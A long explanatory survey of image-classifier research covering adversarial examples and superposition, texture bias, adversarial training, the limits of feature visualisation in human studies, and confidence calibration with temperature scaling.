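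If an attacker reduces the fox to 0.83 and adds 0.17 each of badger, deer and hare, the reading for "badger" becomes 0.76 and the reading for "fox" 0.74, even though the fox is still by far the strongest thing in the image. Most of the shift comes from the deer and the hare, which pull the layer's two numbers towards the badger's side of the wheel. If the layer had seven numbers instead of two, the readings would have been 0.83 for "fox" and 0.17 for "badger". Real layers store far more features, so an attacker can make a much smaller change to each one, just as many tiny pixel changes can add up in a weighted sum.

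In this account, the pattern that raises the "badger" score need not resemble a badger or appear in any photograph of one. It can combine traces of unrelated things that the classifier happens to represent in the same space as badgers. The classifier responds to the combination even though it never learned it as a sign of anything.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues checked the geometry in small artificial networks, one of which had seven labels in two dimensions. They calculated the most effective small change from the directions alone and compared it with the changes an optimiser found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When a network had as many dimensions as labels, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

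In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects a network's vulnerability to small changes, and whether that vulnerability affects superposition. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct all 100. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because rarer features interfere less when they share space. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt, except that they became temporarily more resistant when their features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

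They then trained the same kinds of network on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. These networks became more resistant to attack and stored fewer features per dimension, and their features interfered with one another about half as much.

For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Gorton and Lewis could test only how resistance to attacks affects superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They also could not measure superposition directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features, and assumed that more superposition makes this harder. The activity of networks trained to resist attacks was consistently easier to rebuild.

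The non-robust-features account could also explain this result, although they write that they can think of no other reason for it. If training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features will be left to rebuild, whether or not interference ever made the network vulnerable.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in ResNet18. In the last stage, photographs activated 126 features on average, and photographs altered by a strong attack activated 351. The interference account predicts this increase, although a simpler one-step attack barely changed the number.

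Stevinson and colleagues looked for interference in vision transformers by inserting a narrow layer just before the logits. They used the directions of the labels in that layer to predict how an attack aimed at one label would affect the others. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, as many as there are labels. The network with the two-dimensional layer had an accuracy of only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten.

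In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights made the features occupy fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference between labels therefore seems to govern attacks mainly when the features have few dimensions to share. The measurement does not include interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

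### What would separate the two accounts

Under both accounts, the vulnerability comes from something the network learned from its data, and networks trained on similar data should share weaknesses. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another when the inputs were independent of one another, compared with 98% when the inputs followed a strong common pattern that forced every network into nearly the same arrangement of directions.

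Ilyas and colleagues think an unrecognisable pattern is something that photographs of the label really contain, whereas Gorton and Lewis think it is a combination of features that may never occur together in a photograph. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled training sets worked because each feature in the combination is useful somewhere. They do not test this, and it is not obvious why training a new network to label a mixture of unrelated features "deer" should help it recognise clean photographs of deer. The result of the shifted-label experiment still fits Ilyas and colleagues' view better.

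A decisive test would vary how many dimensions a real network has for representing features while keeping its training photographs the same. A network with enough dimensions for every feature should resist small changes to an image if interference is the main cause, but extra dimensions will not help if the photographs themselves contain patterns that a small change can reverse. The artificial networks with as many dimensions as labels cannot settle this, because their data contained no such patterns, and changing the correct answer always required a real change in the evidence.

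Neither account explains every case. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Changes of 0.01 flipped almost every answer, although a simple classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9. The task has one obvious feature, so neither a shortage of room nor a hidden pattern can explain the failure. The network was vulnerable because it had bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels. It was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted them.

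Static in an optimised image does not prove that the model has failed to learn the object, either. Fort and Whitaker point out that CLIP reduces the 150,528 values of an image to 512 numbers, so a great many images must share nearly the same vector. These include both recognisable pictures and noise, so an optimiser may produce noise even if CLIP has learned the object well.

### Texture, shape and pasted patches

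Optimised images also repeat motifs such as patches of fur or rows of eyes, which raises the question of whether classifiers label photographs by local details or by the arrangement of the whole. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly labelled these pictures by texture, while people mostly labelled them by shape. In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a classifier that scores small patches separately and combines the scores, ignoring the patches' positions. It was still fairly accurate on ImageNet, so many of the photographs can evidently be classified without using the arrangement of their parts.

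Newer models depend less on texture, but fragments of other pictures still lower their accuracy. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six ways they thought unlikely to occur even in huge collections of web images. "Mosaic" replaces each tile of a photograph with a different picture of similar average colour. "Stickers" pastes between 100 and 1,200 scraps of other photographs, each 16 by 16 pixels, over the image. "Geometric shapes" covers it with squares, circles and stars. Models and people chose from 16 broad labels, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The table shows average accuracy over five strengths of each distortion.

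| | Mosaic | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| ViT-H, first trained as part of CLIP | 45.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| EVA-G, a very large vision transformer | 48.8% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| BEiT-v2-L, another vision transformer | 52.4% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

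In a mosaic, the local details come from other pictures and only the overall layout remains. The average person did far better on mosaics than ResNet-50 and about as well as the best transformers. This fits the older view that convolutional networks rely on local texture.

The sticker results are harder to interpret because the stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object. A wrong answer may mean that the scraps misled the model or that too little of the object was left. The geometric shapes are a rough comparison, since they hide between 62% and 93%. People were about 5 percentage points less accurate with stickers than with shapes, while most of the models in the table were between 14 and 40 points less accurate. That suggests the content of the scraps misleads many models. However, BEiT-v2-L was much more accurate with stickers than with shapes, and the accuracy figures don't show whether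 the wrong answers named things in the scraps.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model recognised the object's shape, either. Fanfei Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify heavily covered images from the visible background. Training the ViT-H on distorted photographs raised its accuracy on images with stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the images contain much more usable information than people or models without that training extract. Models and people also tended to fail on different images, even when their accuracy was similar. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

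### Adversarial training and recognisable gradients

If an ordinary network's optimised images look like static partly because it relies on non-robust features, a network that avoids those features should produce clearer images. Adversarial training aims to create such a network. For each training photograph, the program first searches for the small change that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed photograph. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

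E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where L is the loss, y is the correct label of photograph x, the maximum is over all changes δ below a chosen size, and E is the average over the training data. A pattern that a small change can reverse is no longer worth learning, because the program keeps reversing it.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result for simplified data with two kinds of feature: robust ones that appear in few places and non-robust ones spread throughout the image. In this setting, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

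A classifier loses some accuracy on clean photographs when it is trained adversarially. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, this accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. When attackers could change each colour value by 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% with adversarial training and 0.7% without.

The example with colour and texture shows why the gradient becomes easier to read. The ordinary classifier gives texture ten times the weight of colour, so an optimiser that follows its gradient mainly changes the texture, although foxes and badgers differ much more in colour. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a problem of this kind, with two bell-shaped clouds of data, and found that adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if every measurement varied more than it does. This has the most effect on measurements that hardly vary.

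Suppose the effect is to add 1 to each variance; the exact formula is more complicated. The weights then become 0.5 for colour and about 0.1 for texture. The gradient was 79 degrees from the line between the average badger and the average fox, and is now within 6 degrees of it. Following the gradient now makes a badger look more like a fox.

Deep networks behave similarly. Ilyas and colleagues started with one photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to an unrelated target photograph. The result still looked like the starting photograph when they used an ordinary network, but it looked related to the target when they used an adversarially trained one. When Ang Li and colleagues started from random noise, the ordinary network gave noise-like images and the robust one gave images with recognisable content. The method includes no penalty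 for roughness and no image generator, so the difference has to come from the networks.

In two other 2019 papers, Logan Engstrom and colleagues used this to visualise individual features of robust networks without the usual priors, and Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used it to generate and repair images with a single robust classifier. The interference account explains the clearer images equally well. If adversarial training reduces superposition, as Gorton and Lewis argue, each unit responds to fewer unrelated things, so an optimiser mixes fewer of them into the image.

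Recent work complicates the idea that recognisable features are robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set by matching a robust network's responses, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got 42.2% accuracy against changes of 3/255 but only 2.0% against changes of 8/255. When they used the new network to make another set of images, the images again looked like the photographs they had started from, as they do with an ordinary network.

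Crawford and colleagues conclude that classifiers given ordinary training had learned non-robust patterns in the recognisable images. A picture in which people see a fox can therefore also contain patterns they cannot see, and a classifier may rely on either the visible features or the hidden patterns.

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In tests, it removed most of the bugs specific to one network. But the smallest change needed to alter the shared features was the same as after ordinary training, an average of 0.013 per colour value, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Removing a network's own bugs evidently does not stop it from using patterns that people cannot see.

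Images optimised against an adversarially trained network are clearer, but they are of limited help in understanding an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training changes what a network learns, so the images show the robust network's features.

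## Whether a feature visualisation explains how a model handles photographs

An optimised image can activate a unit more than any other image and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs. Suppose a unit reaches its maximum activation of 40 on an optimised tangle of orange fur, while no photograph in ImageNet takes it above 12. Predicting whether the unit will respond to a fox in long grass or a ginger cat requires knowing how its activation varies between 0 and 12 across photographs.

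These figures are invented, but the gap is realistic. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that optimised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do.

Whether such an image explains the unit depends on what counts as an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a measure called explanation utility:

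utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

One measure of an explanation's utility compares how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new cases with and without the explanation. A striking picture that does not improve people's predictions has a utility of zero. The standard is demanding, but it suits feature visualisations because researchers use them to form expectations about how a model handles photographs.

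### Separating causes from their companions

There was good reason to expect optimised images to do well by this standard. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to the whole face, the eyes or only the fur. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that optimisation can tell these apart. Optimisation that starts from noise adds features that raise the unit's response, and nothing in the process favours features that merely appear alongside them in photographs. If the resulting image shows eyes without a face, eyes are probably enough to activate the unit.

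The argument is incomplete because an optimised image can contain patterns, such as static, that make a unit respond but never appear in photographs. These patterns can't explain how the unit responds to photographs. Priors remove the static, but *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that strong priors can bring back the misleading correlations that optimisation was meant to exclude.

An example in "Feature Visualization" also shows how easily a single image can mislead. The optimised image for a unit in GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and his co-authors then optimised several images at once to activate the unit while differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit generally had this texture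 too, including one of a spoon with much the same colour and texture as a dog's coat.

Optimisation suggested the better hypothesis here, but only after a change of method, and the hypothesis was checked against photographs. Rewarding difference between images can also make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in them. Another unit responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, so no single image could have shown everything it responded to. The article concludes that feature visualisation will never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself.

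### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that needs no human judges. If an image optimised for "fox" explains how a network processes photographs of foxes, the image and the photographs should activate many of the same units as they pass through the network. They tested this on Inception-V1 with images optimised for its labels, because the purpose of a label's output score is already known.

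They picked ten labels at random and made ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They ran these images and ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it mislabelled. For each layer, they then measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs with the same label
- two photographs with different labels
- a photograph and an optimised image for the same label

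Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations in each image from weakest to strongest and compares the rankings. It is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calling the three averages s_same, s_diff and s_vis, they put the result for each layer on a common scale:

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means that the optimised fox resembles a photograph of a fox as much as another photograph of a fox does. A value of 0 means that the optimised fox resembles a photograph of a fox no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if the three averages were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the result would be 0.1.

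The result was close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

Some difference is harmless, so a value of 0.5 would not be a serious problem. An optimised fox may have odd colours and edges, which would affect the early layers, and it may lack the grass and sky that photographs of foxes share. But the low values continue into layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects, where a useful image of a fox should have something in common with a photograph of one. The later rise is weaker evidence of similar processing than it looks, because the optimiser worked directly on the score at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can still arise by different routes through the network.

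Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why the optimised images did so badly. NINCO is a collection of photographs of things that none of ImageNet's labels cover. Except in the last few layers, the network's activations were still much more similar for two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing than for an optimised image and a photograph with the same label. Optimised images may be far more unfamiliar than anything in NINCO, but that would hardly make them better explanations.

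One weakness of the scale is that it magnifies small differences where photographs with the same label are only slightly more alike than photographs with different labels. The researchers left out the few layers where this gap was below 0.01. They tested only one network this way, with one visualisation method and only for output scores.

Passing the check would not prove much either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow in a meadow would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly also pass, almost by definition.

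Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on photographs practically unchanged.

### What the two extremes leave open

A better optimiser would not remove the difficulty, because we can know where a function is highest and lowest and still know little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this well-known fact as a theorem about visualisations.

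Let f(x) be a unit's response to an image x. A perfect visualisation would supply the images with the lowest and highest responses (the argmin and argmax), along with those responses, f_min and f_max. A person then uses some rule to turn these facts into a prediction p(x) for every other image. One simple rule is to always predict the value halfway between f_min and f_max, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

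The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any rule, there is another possible unit f′ with the same four facts and some image x for which

|f′(x) − p(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

This remains true if the person knows that f is a neural network, or that it only ever rises as its inputs rise.

An example with one variable shows why. Let x be the share of an image that orange fur covers, and compare two units:

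| Share covered by fur | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units reach their lowest value with no fur and their highest with fur from edge to edge, so the same two pictures can represent both. But when a fox fills half the frame, unit A does not respond at all and unit B responds fully. Any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The two pictures do not even settle whether the response will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range, which Geirhos and colleagues also prove in general. (The flat stretches create ties for the highest and lowest image. Tilting them slightly removes the ties and hardly changes the gap.)

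Extra knowledge about the unit helps only if it is very strong. If f is a straight line in one variable, its two extremes determine it. With two or more variables, the extremes can fail to determine even a weighted sum. When pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the image that maximises a weighted sum sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. This image shows the sign of each weight but not its size, so a sum that depends almost entirely on one corner of the image can have the same maximising image as one that uses all of it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a constraint on the image could help. For instance, with a penalty on overall magnitude, pixels with larger weights change more. A prior can therefore sometimes add information about a unit as well as obscure it.

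### Does the worst case matter for trained networks?

The theorem proves that a misleading twin is possible for every unit, but not that training would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues defend its relevance by pointing out that their counterexamples are very simple. Units A and B each consist of two straight pieces and differ mainly in where the response begins, which a network can set with a single added constant. A network could easily learn either during training. How often networks learn units that fool people is an open question, and answering it would take a much better theory of what training produces.

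People do better than chance when they use optimised images to predict how real units behave, so trained networks must be more orderly than the theorem's worst case. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer cannot tell in advance which units are orderly. They are right, but the same objection applies to almost any conclusion from limited evidence. For example, as their paper acknowledges, two units can share their ten most activating photographs and differ on the next thousand. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a visualisation as a guarantee of how a unit behaves, but it gives no reason to prefer photographs. Only experiments can show how useful either kind of picture is.

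The researchers made a first attempt to identify which trained units are predictable. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from strongly activating photographs, optimised them further and measured the angle by which the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were somewhat easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and people's accuracy. But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no such relationship, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

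### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people can predict the responses of channels inside Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

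Ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images as references and 92% of the time with photographs. With no references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The optimised images therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, and the photographs by about 40. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped more.

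A second experiment with 23 participants gave a wider gap, 72% against 91%. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. Channels the researchers had picked because their optimised images looked clear were not significantly easier than random ones. This is some evidence that hand-picking is not the main problem with published visualisations.

Borowski and colleagues tested people on photographs after giving one group photographs to study. They defend this choice on the grounds that researchers mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images. The comparison is fair for that purpose, even if it could seem to favour the group that studied photographs. It doesn't show whether optimised images would be more useful for predicting how units respond to strange images.

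*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later identified a more serious flaw in this kind of task. Participants could use the weakly activating references alone to rule out the photograph that resembled them. The study replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

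Accuracy on the task therefore overstates what people have understood, and by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-50 had earlier scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer comes out ahead if each score is measured from its own baseline. However, ruling out the wrong photograph does not fully explain the advantage of natural references. When Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

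### Guessing which part of a photograph matters

Choosing between whole photographs does not test the claim about causes. Someone who believes that a unit detects dogs' faces will pick the right photograph even if the unit responds only to fur. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict how covering part of a picture would affect a unit's response.

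The experiment used photographs that strongly activated a unit in Inception-V1. Each photograph was copied twice, with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a different place in each copy. In one copy the covered square lowered the unit's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. There were 323 crowdworkers, and the main comparison used 50 in each of five groups. Four groups saw different references: optimised images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references.

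If optimised images isolate causes, they should have helped people most in this experiment. People who saw them were right 67% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for people who saw other kinds of reference image and 60% for people who saw none. Every kind of image therefore improved accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points.

A simple rule explains the 60%. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gets 63% right, without any knowledge of the unit. Careless participants do not explain the low scores, because two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

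The square is crude because it can hide much more than the detail that drives a unit. People tended to do better when its two positions made a larger difference to the unit's response. A finer test might favour optimised images, but this experiment does not support the idea that they reveal causes better than photographs do, which is the main argument for making them.

### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

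Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and larger networks might have clearer units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the task with two photographs, this time to test 767 units in nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. Some of the networks were trained on 400 million images, and the others on about a million.

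With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on Inception-V1. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network on which the team compared them, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Optimised images for that network helped substantially more than those for an ordinary ResNet-50, as their clearer appearance would suggest.

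So far, every photograph that people had to judge came from the very top or bottom of a unit's range. For two networks, the team then used slightly less extreme photographs, from about the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. People's accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimised images. It also dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

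This is probably the most important result of the three studies for explaining ordinary behaviour, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. The team checked that the responses tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak of very strong ones, so the harder photographs were not obviously a different kind of case. The references had shown people what happens at the extremes, which helped them little with less extreme photographs. The same difficulty arose with units A and B, but here it occurs in trained networks.

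All these experiments used optimised images in the style of *Feature Visualization*, and newer methods might do better. In VITAL's user study, for example, people recognised what the images showed much more easily, but they were not asked to predict how a unit would respond to new photographs.

### What researchers show people now

Researchers now often use alternatives to both the single neuron and the single picture. Because of superposition, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore often interpret the features that a sparse autoencoder finds instead.

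*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this approach to every layer of three vision transformers. For each feature, the researchers displayed the images, the labels and the individual patches (the squares into which the network cuts an image) that activated it most. The patches were especially useful in early layers, where they clarified features that made no sense from whole images. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A feature in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

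The researchers rated a mixture of features and neurons without knowing which were which, and 16 people from outside the field rated them too. Both groups found the features clearer than the neurons in every layer. These ratings only measure whether people think they can see a pattern, and people's confidence is a poor guide to whether the pattern is right.

Colin and colleagues tested understanding more directly. For each autoencoder feature, they showed people an optimised image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active in those photographs. Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. They had to know what they were looking for, because there was no wrong photograph to rule out. In a separate task, people described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers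 about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect click, the median score was 86 for an ordinary vision transformer trained on labelled images, about 80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71 for DINOv2. People can therefore predict something about these features. But the participants who described DINOv2's features were the most confident, even though their descriptions agreed least with one another and DINOv2 had the lowest click score. Everyone saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the scores do not show what the optimised image contributed.

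Even a correct description of what activates a feature does not show what the network uses it for. In *SALVE*, Vegard Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on a small ResNet that distinguishes ten ImageNet labels. The photographs that most activated one of its features showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes, which might suggest that both labels depend on towers. Flovik then edited the network's final weights to weaken the feature. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, which have other distinctive features such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy also rose slightly for chainsaws, which would have been hard to predict from the photographs.

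## What calibration promises about a confidence score

Researchers can check how often a classifier's confident answers are right using only a large set of photographs with known labels. They don't need to explain why the classifier responds to an image, which is what they use feature visualisations for.

A classifier is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. If it gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

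P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the classifier's top label, Y is the correct label and P̂ is the confidence. The probability is over images drawn at random from some collection.

### Measuring the gap

Few photographs share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins, for example 90% to 100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

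ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, and labels another 100 with 65% confidence and gets 63 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.02. Each bin holds half the images, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Both points in the example lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident. The ECE would be the same if the classifier were underconfident by the same amount, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap. The diagram shows the direction, but not how many images each bin holds.

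Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a classifier gives 85% confidence to its labels for 50 images of foxes and 50 of badgers, and gets all the foxes and 35 of the badgers right, the bin's accuracy is 85%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, although the score is 15 points too low for foxes and 15 too high for badgers.

Both measures also assume that each photograph has a single correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) instead pairs each photograph with the distribution of labels that people gave it.

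### One temperature for every image

The simplest way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Values of T above 1 lower the confidence, and values below 1 raise it. For the photograph with logits 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in "fox" is 94%. Setting T to 2 lowers this to 74%, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to 99.7%. Dividing by a positive number keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

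To choose T, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and find the value that minimises cross-entropy on labelled photographs not used in training. If the classifier in the example above has only two labels, the best value is about 1.64. It lowers the 95% scores to 86% and the 65% scores to 59%, and the ECE falls from 0.06 to about 0.02. The correction is imperfect because the same temperature applies to every score, while the high scores needed a large change and the low ones hardly any.

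The temperature matters even more for CLIP, whose raw scores are similarities between an image and a caption. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides these similarities by a temperature of 0.01 before applying softmax. With two captions, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 then give a confidence of 99.3%. Dividing by 0.05 instead would give 73%.

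### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by showing how poorly calibrated the networks of 2017 were. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels, the average confidence of an old five-layer LeNet was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.013. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, it reduced the ECE from 0.055 to 0.019. A more flexible method, with separate weights for every pair of labels, overfitted the calibration photographs and raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE to 0.255.

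The likely cause is that larger logits still reduce the loss after a network has learned to label its training photographs correctly. During one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on test photographs got worse, so the network was becoming more accurate but less well calibrated.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the best networks of its time, such as vision transformers, were better calibrated than their predecessors and held up better on altered images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that still newer networks are underconfident.

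Three recent networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were compared with three older designs (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer) on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than ViT-B/16 (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 against 0.038). The recent networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. This was easy to fix on familiar photographs, where temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT-B/16's to 0.021.

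Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the networks differ in architecture, pretraining and training methods. Pretraining on a larger collection does not explain the difference alone, since ViT-B/16 had that too. Label smoothing, a common training method that lowers the target for the correct label below 100%, may contribute. With 1,000 labels and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is about 90%. A network that met this target on every photograph would always be right but would be underconfident by about 10 points.

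The team then tested the networks on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet: 95 sets of artificially corrupted photographs, a newly collected test set called ImageNet-V2, and ImageNet-A, the collection of clear photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent ones. On the corrupted photographs, the recent networks' ECE fell as the corruption worsened, even though they made more mistakes.

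Much of that apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling. Accuracy tends to fall faster than confidence when images become unfamiliar. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on clear photographs with an average confidence of 80%, and right 70% of the time on blurred ones with an average confidence of 70%. Its calibration error vanishes on the blurred photographs only because it was underconfident on the clear ones. Correcting that underconfidence may raise its confidence on blurred photographs to 80%, which is 10 points too high.

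EVA showed much the same pattern. On the two most severe levels of corruption, temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs made its ECE worse by 0.018 and 0.034. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A. Its uncorrected scores stayed too low even under severe corruption, so part of its steadiness is real, in that its confidence rose less relative to its accuracy than the older networks' did.

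These findings held only partly for medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, the convolutional networks, whatever their generation, were better calibrated than the transformers on all four tasks. On corrupted skin images, calibration error again rose with classification error.

### Comparing calibration methods on 420 models

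Artificial blur and noise may be a poor guide to how images change in real use, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested mostly natural changes, such as wildlife cameras in new places, mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples stained in other hospitals. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, using five training objectives, and compared ten ways of correcting the confidence scores afterwards. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks, such as CLIP and DINOv2, already trained on huge image collections.

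The models that started from foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images, with every correction tested. A separate test indicated that this was due to the pretraining, not the models' size.

For single models, the most reliable correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for fitting the temperature. The target for each texture was equal probability for every label. With about one texture for every ten ordinary images, calibration on shifted images improved across the tasks, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complex method designed for the purpose.

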